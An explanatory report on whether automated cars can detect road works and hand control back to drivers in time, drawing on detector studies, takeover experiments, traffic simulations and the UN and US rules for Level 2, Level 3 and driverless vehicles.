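A car could raise an alarm when it detects signs and cones, instead of relying on its own confidence estimate. A sharp old line doesn't make the cone beside it any harder to see, so a detector could catch some of the silent failures that lane confidence misses.

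But a system can recognise road works and still fail to drive through them. On the federal test track, car B detected the barrels every time but failed 17 of 39 runs. Sahu and colleagues' camera and lidar model, which they designed and trained for the task, fully succeeded on only 34% of 211 simulated routes through road works. SimLingo, which was not trained on their dataset, fully succeeded on 37%.

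Early results can overstate how well detectors work. In *A Computer Vision Approach for Autonomous Cars to Drive Safe*, Ahammed, Hossain and Obermaisser (2024) trained a detector on simulated images of cones, beacons and barriers, and it reached a mean average precision of over 94%. But they had discarded every image without one of these obstacles, so the score doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on an ordinary road. Ghosh and colleagues trained detectors for 15 kinds of object, which scored about 30% on real photographs, or 48% by a more lenient standard.

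Detecting road works as a whole is easier than finding every object in them. Ghosh and colleagues used a rule that classed an image as road works if it contained at least three objects of at least two kinds, covering at least 10% of the image. In two large driving datasets, 85% and 77% of the images the rule picked showed road works. They don't report how many images of road works it missed.

This rule suits a search through stored images better than a warning system. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a drum 0.9 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers about 4,500 pixels at 10 m. Covering 10% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image would take 46 such drums. In practice, only a truck or a long barrier that was already close would meet the rule.

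*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* reports the most relevant test, of a detector that tracks whether the car is outside, approaching, inside or leaving road works. In 490 video sequences from ROADWork, the detector found 96.5% of the stretches inside road works, and 68.7% of its "inside" detections were correct.

Those figures are encouraging, but they don't measure timing. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps the true stretch at any moment, so one that begins halfway through the works counts the same as one that begins at the first cone. The detected moment of entry was off by an average of 4.7 seconds, early or late. If the detector is 4.7 seconds late at 65 mph, the car will have travelled 448 feet, which is longer than the whole 390-foot taper.

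The detector was weakest on the approach to the road works, where its predicted stretches overlapped the true ones by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The approach matters most for a handover because an alarm there gives the driver the most time.

The design may be part of the reason. The software sorts objects into four groups (signs, channelising devices, work vehicles and workers) and averages the highest confidence in each to get an object score. This score is at most 0.25 if the car has passed only warning signs, and at most 0.50 if it has passed signs and cones. A second model scores how well the whole image matches the phrase "active construction site", and the combined score is 0.6 × the object score + 0.4 × the image score. Even with a perfect image score, signs and cones would reach only 0.70, the threshold for entry.

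The software also smooths the score by adding 30% of the new value to 70% of the old one at each image. It leaves the road works state only when the score drops below 0.45, and the gap between the two thresholds stops the alarm from flickering on and off. Smoothing causes little of the delay. If the score jumped from 0 to 0.9, the smoothed value would pass 0.70 after five images, which takes a third of a second at the system's 15 images a second.

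A detector designed for handovers should give much more weight to the first sign, though it would then react to more signs that don't apply to the car's lane. Signs are also hard to read from afar. Ghosh and colleagues found that standard text-reading software got 13% of words right on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and about 35% when they enlarged the signs first. With the same example camera, a sign 1.2 m wide is that small beyond about 38 m, a distance a car at 65 mph covers in 1.3 seconds. A longer lens would help, and so would reacting to the sign's colour and shape without reading it.

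False alarms on ordinary roads would be a nuisance too. The paper on the four-phase detector gives 2.6 an hour in one place and 4.2 in another, which at 60 mph is one every 14 to 23 miles. A car's detector may also perform worse in a city it was not trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared a detector adapted to new cities without labelled images with one trained on labelled images, and measured a gap in average precision of 12.6 points for drums and 20.7 for vertical panels.

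Road conditions are another possible trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict lane-keeping failures from factors such as speed, curvature and the state of the markings. The predicted risk was markedly higher on bends with a radius below about 167 m, and reliability typically declined above 60.7 mph. A smooth path through the example lane shift has a radius of about 840 m, so its curvature would not trigger an alarm. The speed in the example would trigger one, but the same speed threshold would also trigger alarms during most freeway driving.

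The usefulness of a road works detector depends on what its alarm is for. If a Level 3 feature's operational design domain excludes road works, the feature needs a detector, and an alarm at every site is correct even where the car could have driven through safely. If the feature can handle most road works, the same alarm predicts failure poorly. With one failure per 100 sites, 99 of every 100 correct detections would lead to a needless request for the driver to take over.

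For a feature of the second kind, the detector would be more useful if it changed how the car interprets its other evidence. Once it detects a sign or a cone, the car can compare the lines with the cones and require more confidence before it continues. Needless alarms then occur mostly in road works, where they are easier to justify. But the stricter checks never start if the car misses the works altogether, as Waymo's cars did at the closed ramps in Phoenix.

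A road works detector is plausibly a better trigger than low lane confidence, but this is untested because neither the lane-confidence studies nor the detector studies ran both triggers on the same drives. OpenLKA could support a first comparison because it stores video, lane confidence and disengagements together, and its labels include construction scenes. Researchers could run a road works detector on the video and measure how many seconds before each failure the two alarms would have sounded.

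## Can a driver take over safely at road works?

An alarm helps only if the driver can take control before the car reaches the cones. In a simulator and on a test track, all the drivers who had about ten seconds' notice took control in time. But some drivers need longer, and at motorway speed a car that sounds the alarm only when its camera detects the cones is unlikely to give even ten seconds' notice.

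### From the request to steady steering

A Level 3 driver who is playing a game on a tablet has to notice the takeover request, look up, get hands and feet to the controls, understand the scene, choose a path and steer steadily along it. Some of these steps can overlap, such as reaching for the wheel while looking up, but the driver has to look carefully at the road before choosing between an old lane marking and a new one.

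Researchers often measure only takeover time, which runs from the request to take over until the driver switches the automation off by steering, braking or pressing a button. A driver can do any of these before understanding the scene. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) points out that takeover time does not predict how well someone then drives. A slow takeover can end well if the driver responds quickly and correctly afterwards, though it leaves less time to do so.

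In a review of 129 studies, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some drivers had practised and some had something in their hands. Individual drivers vary even more. FHWA's *Effects of Work Zone Infrastructure on Transitioning From Automated to Manual Driving* (2024) describes a simulator experiment in which average times were between 4 and 7 seconds, but the slowest distracted driver took 21 seconds and the slowest undistracted driver took 25.

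Those requests came at random moments, for no visible reason on the road, so the drivers had little reason to hurry. Even so, a system that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time. FHWA argues that requests should come early enough for at least 95% of drivers to take over safely.

Drivers need longer to drive steadily than to take back control. Pipkorn and colleagues mention a test on public roads, with no obstacle to deal with, in which all the drivers were driving steadily again within five seconds. If those five seconds begin when the driver takes control, someone who takes three seconds to take over could need up to eight seconds to drive steadily. With ten seconds' notice, that could leave two seconds before the cones, which the driver might need to work out which lane is open.

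### How far the car travels in ten seconds

At 130 km/h, a common motorway limit in Europe, a car covers 36.1 m a second, so ten seconds take 361 m.

| Time | What it stands for | Distance at 65 mph | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | Average takeover time in the review | 79 m | 98 m |
| 8 s | Takeover plus five seconds to steady the car | 232 m | 289 m |
| 10 s | A common notice period in experiments | 291 m | 361 m |
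| 25 s | The slowest driver in the simulator experiment | 726 m | 903 m |

Cameras can rarely read the lanes from that far away. Babić and colleagues recorded a median range of 40 m for lines at night, a distance a car covers in 1.1 seconds at 130 km/h. FHWA cites a field test in which vehicles read signs with hidden barcodes from 312 feet (95 m) by day and 282 feet (86 m) at night, which gives about two and a half seconds at the same speed.

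The distance at which a camera can detect cones and drums depends on the lens and the software. With the example camera used earlier, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a drum 0.9 m tall is 2.5 pixels tall at 361 m. If the software needs at least 10 pixels, it can detect the drum from 90 m, or 2.5 seconds away at 130 km/h. To detect it from 361 m, the car would need a lens with four times the focal length, which has a much narrower view. A lane shift is harder to detect, because a line 15 cm wide is less than half a pixel across at 361 m.

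A car that detects the works only from the cones therefore gives its driver slightly less than the average takeover time. Braking that late barely helps, since at a moderate 3 m/s² the car would take 2.8 seconds instead of 2.5 to cover the 90 m. If it had detected the works from 361 m away, it could have stopped at that rate with 144 m to spare.

Signs give much more time. In the American freeway layout described earlier, a car travelling at 65 mph has 54 seconds before the lane shift if it responds as it passes the first sign, but only 10.5 seconds if it responds at the last one, 1,000 feet before the shift. At 130 km/h, the same distances would give 43 and 8.4 seconds. A system that can read only the last sign therefore gives the driver about the shortest warning that the experiments support.

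### Takeovers at cones

Pipkorn and colleagues tested 17 drivers on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. The drivers sat in a Volvo that followed another car. A second driver simulated the automation by steering from the back seat. The drivers being tested played a game on a tablet until the request to take over came, 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. The car in front hid the cones for the first 5 to 7 of those seconds, then changed lanes to reveal them.

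Most drivers had their hands on the wheel and had looked up within two seconds, and most had switched the automation off within three. Many looked at the instrument display before they looked at the road. All of them got through the cones without a collision, whether they had been driving manually or had just spent 4.5 or 14 minutes in automated mode.

The researchers looked for automation after-effects, meaning that people drive worse after a takeover. They compared each driver's steering and speed after the takeover with the same driver's steering and speed on a manual run through the cones.

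| Average for 17 drivers | Manual driving | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |
| Time left before the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 64.7 km/h | 68.1 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |
| Largest steering angle | 15.8° | 17.1° | 19.1° |

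After automation, the drivers began steering no later than in the manual run, and probably a little earlier. They also drove faster and turned the wheel further. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the car slowed slightly while the drivers found the accelerator, and that the drivers then sped up to catch the car in front. On the same path, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the higher speed alone would account for most of the increase in sideways acceleration after the short period of automation and about half of it after the long one.

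None of these changes is alarming in itself, and earlier simulator studies found larger ones, including late steering and harsher swerves. In the simulator studies that Pipkorn and colleagues compare with theirs, the request and the obstacle appeared together, so drivers were still reaching for the wheel when they needed to steer. On the track, drivers completed all but three of the takeovers before the cones came into view. They had also practised on the same cones, which may have helped as much as the early request.

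Takeovers took longer after 14 minutes because four of the 17 drivers had trouble switching the automation off. Drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds, and these four let go too soon and had to try again. Without them, the average falls from 3.53 to 3.12 seconds, close to the average for the shorter period. Carmakers could avoid the problem by letting drivers take over with the steering wheel or the brake.

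All 17 drivers worked for Volvo, although not on automated driving, and they drove at no more than about 70 km/h. At that speed a car travels only 194 m in ten seconds. The test is good evidence for a system that drives in slow traffic, but much weaker evidence for one that approaches a taper at 130 km/h.

In a 2015 simulator experiment that FHWA describes, Melcher and colleagues gave drivers ten seconds' notice to take control when the car reached road works that required a lane change. The drivers were playing a quiz on a phone. They first finished the question and put the phone on the passenger seat, and all of them took control in time. Afterwards, 68% thought ten seconds was about right and 30% wanted longer.

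Nagy, da Luz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicle Takeover Performance in Work-Zone Environment*, gave 14 drivers far more time. Their simulated car issued its takeover request at the first sign, 1,000 m before a lane closure, which is 44 seconds at the average speed of 82.6 km/h. The range of steering angles averaged 47 degrees, compared with 39 degrees for manual driving, but it varied so much between drivers that a group of 14 can't show whether the difference is real. The paper does not report takeover times.

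They do summarise two studies relevant to how the car should ask the driver to take over. Naujoks, Mai and Neukum studied missing lane lines, temporary lanes at road works and sharp bends. Drivers steered better when the request combined a sound with a visual signal than when it was only visual, especially in the bends. In the study by Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, people who had been doing another task judged the road works situation to be more critical. A driver looking at a screen may miss a silent icon, so a carmaker should not rely on an icon alone.

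Level 3 automation may also have benefits at lane closures that takeover times don't measure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulator Study Found Participants Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025) reports that people with Level 3 automation were less likely to crash while changing lanes than drivers without it. This result covers lane changes in a simulator and doesn't show that a distracted driver can take over at the last moment.

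### Where drivers look

A Level 2 system may not issue a takeover request, so the driver has to notice the road works. *The Distraction Potential of Driving a Partially Automated Vehicle* (Biondi, Sahoo and Jajo, 2025) compared manual and partially automated driving on real roads before, within and after road works. Their preprint, *Tesla Autopilot Through Constructions*, identifies the car as a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver assistance system.

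With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the touchscreen more often, both before the road works and inside them. They did not spend more time looking at the road when they entered the works. Their mental workload was about the same in both driving modes and on all three sections of road. The works may not have felt demanding enough to make drivers stop looking at the screen.

At 65 mph, a car travels 58 m during a two-second glance at the screen, about half the length of the 119 m taper in the earlier example. But Biondi and colleagues measured glances and workload, not crashes or late takeovers. Their preprint referred to the "perniciousness" of partially automated driving. In the published version this became "potential perniciousness", which suits the evidence better.

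The glance result fits other research. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when a partially automated system was on. The findings on workload conflict. Some studies found no change from manual driving, while another found that supervising the system for a long time was more work.

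Even a driver who is facing forward can miss the cones. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* discusses inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, many people counting the passes in a ball game miss a person in a gorilla suit. Eye-tracking cameras can detect a driver's glance at a touchscreen, but they can't confirm that a driver looking at two sets of lane markings has noticed that the markings conflict.

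Distraction at road works also affects people who drive manually. Lioi, Portera and colleagues (2025), in *How cognitive distraction affects motorway short-term work zone safety along curves*, used a simulator to study road works on bends. Distracted drivers fixed their eyes on a few parts of the scene, mainly the inside of the carriageway, while undistracted drivers looked over a wider area. The distracted drivers also reacted late to unexpected events. A driver who has just taken over from automation may need to scan that wider area to find the open lane.

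Some Level 2 drivers do much more than glance away from the road. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners described letting their minds wander or even falling asleep with Autopilot on, and hanging weights on the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand. Interviews can't show how common this is, but a driver who is asleep as the car approaches the taper can't be the backup that Level 2 requires.

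Drivers are allowed to look away from the road at Level 3, and most probably will. FHWA cites an experiment on a public highway in which drivers handed control to what they believed was a fully automated car. During the first automated stretch, 78% did something unrelated to driving, and 93% did so during the second. Designers should therefore plan for a driver who has to go through every step of taking over.

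### The federal trial of earlier and more detailed notice

FHWA tested whether better notice would help drivers using Level 2 automation at a lane closure. Eighty-eight people drove a car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control along an airfield runway in Texas marked out as a four-lane road. They approached the closure at about 50 mph, and the first warning sign stood 1,500 feet before it.

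Each person drove through the road works twice, once with no message in the car and once with one of four messages. The message appeared with a chime on a tablet near the top of the dashboard. Two of the messages gave only a general warning of road works ahead. The other two added the distance to the closure and which way to merge.

| What the message imitated | Where it appeared | Content | Drivers | Average time spent looking at the display |
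|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car that recognises an ordinary sign | 312 feet before the first sign | General warning | 22 | 0.71 s |
| A car that reads a coded sign | 312 feet before the first sign | Distance and merge direction | 21 | 1.44 s |
| A radio message from the site | 1,640 feet before the first sign | General warning | 22 | 0.51 s |
| A radio message with details of the site | 1,640 feet before the first sign | Distance and merge direction | 23 | 1.48 s |

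On average, drivers switched the system off 803 feet (11 seconds) before the closure without a message and 1,230 feet (17 seconds) before it with one. With a message, they also moved into the open lane about 440 feet sooner. These gains are useful for Level 2 drivers, who might otherwise react only when they see the signs or cones.

Earlier notice alone did not help. The early messages appeared about 43 seconds before the closure and the later ones about 25 seconds before. Of the four groups, drivers who got the early general warning switched off the automation last, about 1,060 feet before the closure, while those who got the early detailed message switched it off first, at 1,380 feet. Drivers waited an average of 27 seconds after an early message and 8 seconds after a later one, so they mostly spent the extra time driving as before.

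The detail seems to have made the difference, perhaps because "merge left", unlike "work zone ahead", gives a driver something to do. Drivers with the early detailed message changed lanes an average of 1,840 feet before the closure, which was 460 feet before their average switch-off point. If both averages are right, many of them changed lanes with the system still on. With only about 22 people in each group, the exact ranking of the four messages is less certain than the benefit of getting any message.

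When a message was detailed, drivers looked at the display for nearly 1.5 seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 feet. Messages in general also reduced the time drivers spent looking at the warning signs by 0.66 seconds. FHWA considers these effects minimal, which is reasonable when the closure is still 25 seconds away. Just before the taper, the same message would take the driver's eyes off the road when they most need to watch it.

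FHWA also takes the average of 8 seconds after a later message as support for a minimum notice of 10 seconds. This inference is weak because an average below 10 seconds does not show that the slowest drivers could take over within 10 seconds. These drivers also had 25 seconds, so they had no need to hurry.

The trial was also easier than real driving because there was no other traffic and the instructions told drivers to observe the messages and take control for the works. The team left out the flashing arrow board that normally marks a lane closure, because drivers could have seen it from over a mile away and ignored the tablet. On a real road, the board might prompt some drivers to switch off the automation earlier even without a message, which would shrink the benefit FHWA measured.

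### Where advance notice comes from

In the trial, the tablet displayed the messages when the car reached a set position; no work site sent them. On public roads, the information would have to come from a digital feed in which a road agency publishes where the works are and which lanes are closed. The car would download the feed, compare it with its own position and route, and alert the driver at a chosen distance. It could also choose another route.

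Alternatively, a transmitter at the site can send the same information directly to approaching cars. FHWA expects transmitters to reach farther than the usual row of warning signs, but some local agencies may find them too expensive. Signs with hidden barcodes are cheaper. The car has to get within about 300 feet to read one, but the driver still gets early warning if the sign stands nearly a mile before the works. The code can carry details such as the merge direction, and in FHWA's trial, drivers who received those details tended to change lanes earlier than those who received a plain warning.

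A digital message can also supply information that the driver has missed. Agencies often use electronic signs to announce queues and closures, but the Department of Transportation warns that automated systems may have difficulty interpreting them. A driver watching a film in a Level 3 car will not read them. If the car includes the same details in its takeover request, the driver at least learns what has changed before looking up.

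The main difficulty is keeping the feed accurate, because road works often move as crews finish one stretch and start the next. Suppose a car is set to alert its driver 43 seconds before a closure at 65 mph. If the crew has moved the taper half a mile towards approaching traffic and nobody has updated the feed, the driver gets 15 seconds. If the crew has moved it a mile, the car reaches the cones before the alert.

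FHWA therefore expects automated cars to need other ways of confirming that the works are there. It would be sensible for the car to use the feed to prepare the driver, and its own sensors to check the details. If the camera detects a sign or a cone before the car reaches the position given in the feed, the car should immediately ask the driver to take over. If the car reaches that position and finds an ordinary road, the driver will have had another false alarm.

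### When many cars hand back control together

The drivers discussed so far had the road more or less to themselves. At a busy lane closure, many cars may issue takeover requests at about the same place. In *Management of Connected and Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Mintsis, Rondinone and colleagues expected this to happen often near road works because of ambiguous lane markings and complex traffic, and they called such places "transition areas".

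Suppose 3,500 vehicles an hour approach a closure, and 40% of them have automation that can't handle it and issue a takeover request. That makes 1,400 requests an hour, or about one every 2.6 seconds. If 10% of those drivers respond too late and their cars start to brake automatically, the vehicles behind have to react to sudden braking 140 times an hour.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, simulated this on Shanghai's outer ring expressway, where works had closed two of the four lanes in one direction. They used SUMO, a program that moves each vehicle according to rules for following and changing lanes. An automated car in the model disengages when its distance to the closure falls below

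distance = threshold × speed + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The second term is the distance the car needs to stop by itself at 3 m/s², which is 82 m at 80 km/h. With a ten-second threshold, the car therefore prompts the driver to take over 305 m before the closure. At 130 km/h, the same rule gives 578 m, far beyond the camera ranges discussed above.

The driver then has a fixed time to respond, for example ten seconds, and if this runs out, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. In earlier work with the same model, 7.7% to 16.2% of takeovers ended in such a manoeuvre, which lasted up to five seconds. Braking at 3 m/s² for five seconds slows a car from 80 to 26 km/h, so most drivers in the model take over before the car stops, but the cars behind still have to brake hard.

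After the takeover, the simulated driver performs below the full level of 1 for a time. Performance at *t* seconds is the smaller of 1 and *A*₀ + *rt*, where *A*₀ is the starting level and *r* the rate of recovery. Xu and colleagues set the average *A*₀ at 0.7 for "aggressive" drivers, who are really the most alert, 0.5 for normal drivers and 0.3 for conservative ones. With *r* at 0.2 per second, the three groups recover in 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds respectively, all faster than the five seconds in the road test that Pipkorn and colleagues cite.

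The simulation counts conflicts, not crashes. A conflict occurs when vehicles would collide if none of them changed course or speed, or when a single vehicle has to swerve or brake to avoid something like a barrier.

| Disengagement threshold | Distance from the closure at 80 km/h | Single-vehicle conflicts | Conflicts between vehicles | Traffic in the runs (vehicles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
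| 5 s | 193 m | 5,212 | 32,803 | 2,500 and 4,500 |
| 10 s | 305 m | 6,820 | 7,470 | 2,500 and 3,500 |
| 15 s | 416 m | 6,254 | 25,309 | 3,500 and 4,500 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that ten seconds is the safest of the three thresholds and that both earlier and later requests cause more conflicts. However, as the last column shows, they never ran the ten-second threshold with the heaviest traffic, which made up half of the runs at the other two thresholds. They also ranked traffic volume as having the largest effect on conflicts between vehicles, so lighter traffic could explain much of the apparent advantage of ten seconds.

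The result for driver style has the same flaw. Alert drivers had the fewest conflicts, which is plausible, but they never drove in the heaviest traffic either. The researchers ran only six of the 27 possible combinations of threshold, driver style and traffic volume, too few to separate the three effects.

Their result for market share is more reliable, because they tested each share of automated vehicles at all three traffic levels and with all three thresholds and driver styles. As the share rose from 0% to 100%, single-vehicle conflicts fell steadily, while conflicts between vehicles and total conflicts tended to rise. Disengagements rose sharply. A plausible explanation is that automated cars keep clear of barriers better than people do, but disrupt the traffic behind them when they hand back control. The researchers ran only three combinations of settings for each share, twice each,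 so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

Other results call for caution about the model. Conflicts fell when there were more lorries, contrary to earlier research on road works, and when speed limits were higher. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because lorries disengage less often and higher limits make speeds more uniform. Both explanations depend on when the simulated cars disengage, the part of the model they consider too simple.

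In the model, a car disengages according to its distance from the closure, regardless of light, weather or the state of the markings. Every car has the exact location of the closure, and none follows an old marking into the cones without a warning, as real cars have done on test tracks. Because the simulation leaves out these silent failures, it can't show whether handing back control early is safer than letting the car try to drive through.

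Drivers' recovery time is a reason to spread the takeover requests out. In the example of 1,400 requests an hour, if each driver needs 2.5 seconds to recover, about one driver is recovering at any moment. If the requests arrive at random, two or more drivers are recovering at once about a quarter of the time, and they are probably close together. A digital feed could make them less likely to be next to each other by having some cars issue their requests 1 km before the closure and others at 500 m. FHWA's trial suggests that the early messages should also tell drivers which way to merge, or many will wait and take over at the same place anyway.

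## What do the rules require when automation reaches road works?

Many experiments give drivers ten seconds' notice, and the UN rules for Level 3 use the same figure. After issuing a takeover request, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. But the request need not come ten seconds before the car reaches the road works. If they are unexpected, the car only has to issue the request once it detects them. Level 2 rules leave the driver responsible throughout, and the UN rules for driverless vehicles are not yet in force.

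### Level 3: a request "upon detection"

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive within a lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The version described here dates from January 2023.

The regulation treats planned and unplanned events differently. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit. An unplanned event is unknown in advance but very likely to happen, and the regulation's examples include "road construction" and "missing lane markings".

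For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. Suppose a car stays at 130 km/h for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking the regulation intends for a minimal risk manoeuvre. It covers 361 m before braking and 163 m while braking, so the request must come at least 524 m before the event. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives 201 m.

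For an unplanned event, the system must issue the request "upon detection", and the rules set no minimum distance. In the earlier example, a camera first detected a drum from 90 m away, a distance the car covers in 2.5 seconds at 130 km/h. If the car did not brake, it would be 271 m past the drum when the ten seconds ended.

The system must keep driving safely while it waits for the driver to take over, so the wait does not allow it to drive into the works. It may slow down, or stop if something blocks its path. It must also be able to stop for a blocked lane from any of its operating speeds. Stopping from 130 km/h within 90 m takes 7.2 m/s², which the regulation classes as an emergency manoeuvre because it exceeds 5 m/s². From 108 km/h, 5 m/s² would be just enough to stop within that distance, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. A maker whose cameras detect cones only from 90 m therefore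 has a good reason to set a lower top speed for the system.

The regulation also requires the system to "recognise all situations" in which it needs to hand back control, so a silent failure at road works could breach the regulation. But the duty to ask the driver to take over applies only after the system detects such a situation, so that duty cannot prevent a silent failure.

The same road works could arguably count as planned or unplanned, depending on what information the car has. If a digital feed shows the works before the driver switches the system on, they count as planned, and the car must be able to stop before reaching them. Without the feed, they are unplanned. A manufacturer that adds a feed may therefore face a stricter duty, which is a poor incentive, although the feed also makes the duty much easier to meet.

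### What happens during the ten seconds

| Time after the request | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Give a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and suspend films, games and other activities on the car's own displays |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and add a vibration or other physical signal if the car is moving |
| From 10 seconds | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

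The manoeuvre normally cannot start until ten seconds have passed, and the driver may still take over after that. It can start at once if the system or the vehicle fails severely. Road works do not count as a severe failure, so a system that has trouble interpreting the layout must still wait the full ten seconds, braking for obstacles where necessary.

A driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The system can also switch off once it detects that the driver has taken hold of the wheel and is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead. That check would detect someone who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but it can't confirm that the driver has understood the layout of the road works.

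After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to Level 2 lane centring. It may give some steering support that fades out, but the driver has to steer. This makes sense at road works, where lane centring might keep following the line that the Level 3 system had trouble interpreting.

If nobody takes over, the car must stop where that minimises risk under the circumstances. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach that place, such as the hard shoulder. If the car has to stay in its lane and the markings are not visible, it must follow "an appropriate trajectory" that takes account of traffic and the road. The regulation does not specify how a system that has lost the lane should find this trajectory. Cones, barriers and the paths of other vehicles are the obvious evidence, so even a system designed to hand over at road works needs some ability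 to interpret them.

### Makers may exclude road works

A maker can design a Level 3 system to leave road works to the driver. The regulation allows the system to operate only where "environmental and infrastructural conditions" permit, and the maker must declare which types of situation trigger a request for the driver to take over.

Mercedes-Benz took this approach with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic. Its published conditions for American drivers included clear lane markings and no construction zone. The company left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it revised in early 2026, so the best-known Level 3 system may no longer be available in new cars.

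### Level 2: the driver stays responsible

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and took effect that September. It states that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle", so waiting for a warning does not excuse a driver who fails to notice the cones.

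"System boundaries" is the regulation's term for the limits of a system's design. If the system detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. If it detects a boundary ahead, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", but the regulation does not specify how many seconds that is.

The system only has to "aim to" detect its boundaries, wording that UNECE uses for requirements a system may not always meet. If the system cannot detect one of its declared boundaries, the maker must document this and justify to the approval authority why it does not make the system unsafe. The regulation therefore allows a Level 2 car to reach road works without recognising them, provided the maker can convince the authority that this is safe. The maker could argue that the driver is watching the road and can easily overpower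 the steering.

UNECE lists road works among the conditions that makers should consider when they describe their systems. For a "Long-Term Construction zone" on a motorway, the maker states on a declaration form whether the zone is a system boundary. The maker can declare that the system will not respond, will respond when it detects the zone, or will give an early warning. A car that does not respond can therefore be lawful. A driver would have to find this out from the manual or the maker's other free material, which must explain the system's boundaries in terms that a non-technical reader can understand.

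If the maker claims a capability, the system must show the required behaviour in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority's own basic track tests use far fewer runs. The car makes two runs, plus a third if it fails one, and passes with two successes. If runs were independent, a system that succeeded half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The maker's evidence for the 90% figure therefore matters more than the track result.

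When a Level 2 car reaches a boundary and a front tyre unintentionally starts to cross a line, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and warn the driver. This requirement addresses lane centring that cuts out at a taper. It helps less when the car stays between two old lines that lead towards the cones, because no tyre crosses a line.

The system must also monitor the driver's eyes and hands. Above 10 km/h, it must tell drivers to look back at the road no more than five seconds after they look away. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 m in five seconds, farther than the length of the 119 m taper in the earlier example. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver facing the road is also thinking about it.

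These rules may change. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs on system boundaries and on detecting a disengaged driver. The UN working party on automated vehicles was formally reviewing it for its May session.

### The American approach: recalls after sale

The United States does not approve car models before sale. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard specifies how lane centring must behave at road works. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker must recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. Waymo's June 2026 recall followed this process.

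Unlike a test before sale, a recall can respond to failures on real roads that nobody thought to test. But it depends on someone finding those failures, which can be hard at Level 2 because a driver who steers away from the cones in time may never report the failure. A maker could also argue that following an old lane line is a known limit that the driver must cover, not a defect. NHTSA could reply that a maker should expect drivers to look away and design for it.

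### Driverless vehicles: rules still in draft

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June 2026 and gives January 2027 as the starting date.

In October 2026, the text the forum voted on was still awaiting legal adoption. A notice from the United Nations (2026) calls it "Draft United Nations Regulation No. [185]". The UN's treaty office received the text on 28 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless enough countries object.

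The forum adopted the same requirements under two agreements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle approved in one country under the 1958 agreement can be sold in the other countries under that agreement without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that does not include mutual recognition, so approval in Germany would not entitle a maker to sell the same driverless car in the United States.

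Inside Global Tech's legal summary, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describes draft rules based on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and can fall back safely when it cannot continue. For road works, the evidence could include test results from lane shifts and closures, but the summary mentions no fixed test procedure.

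The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. A May draft correction in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with a "fallback" to this condition.

In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a comment on the draft guidance, SAE argues that a feature without a human fallback should have to meet the same standard as one with a driver to call on. After leaving its operational design domain, either kind should aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it. At road works with no shoulder, there may be no such place within reach, so the vehicle would have to detect the works early enough to stop before them.

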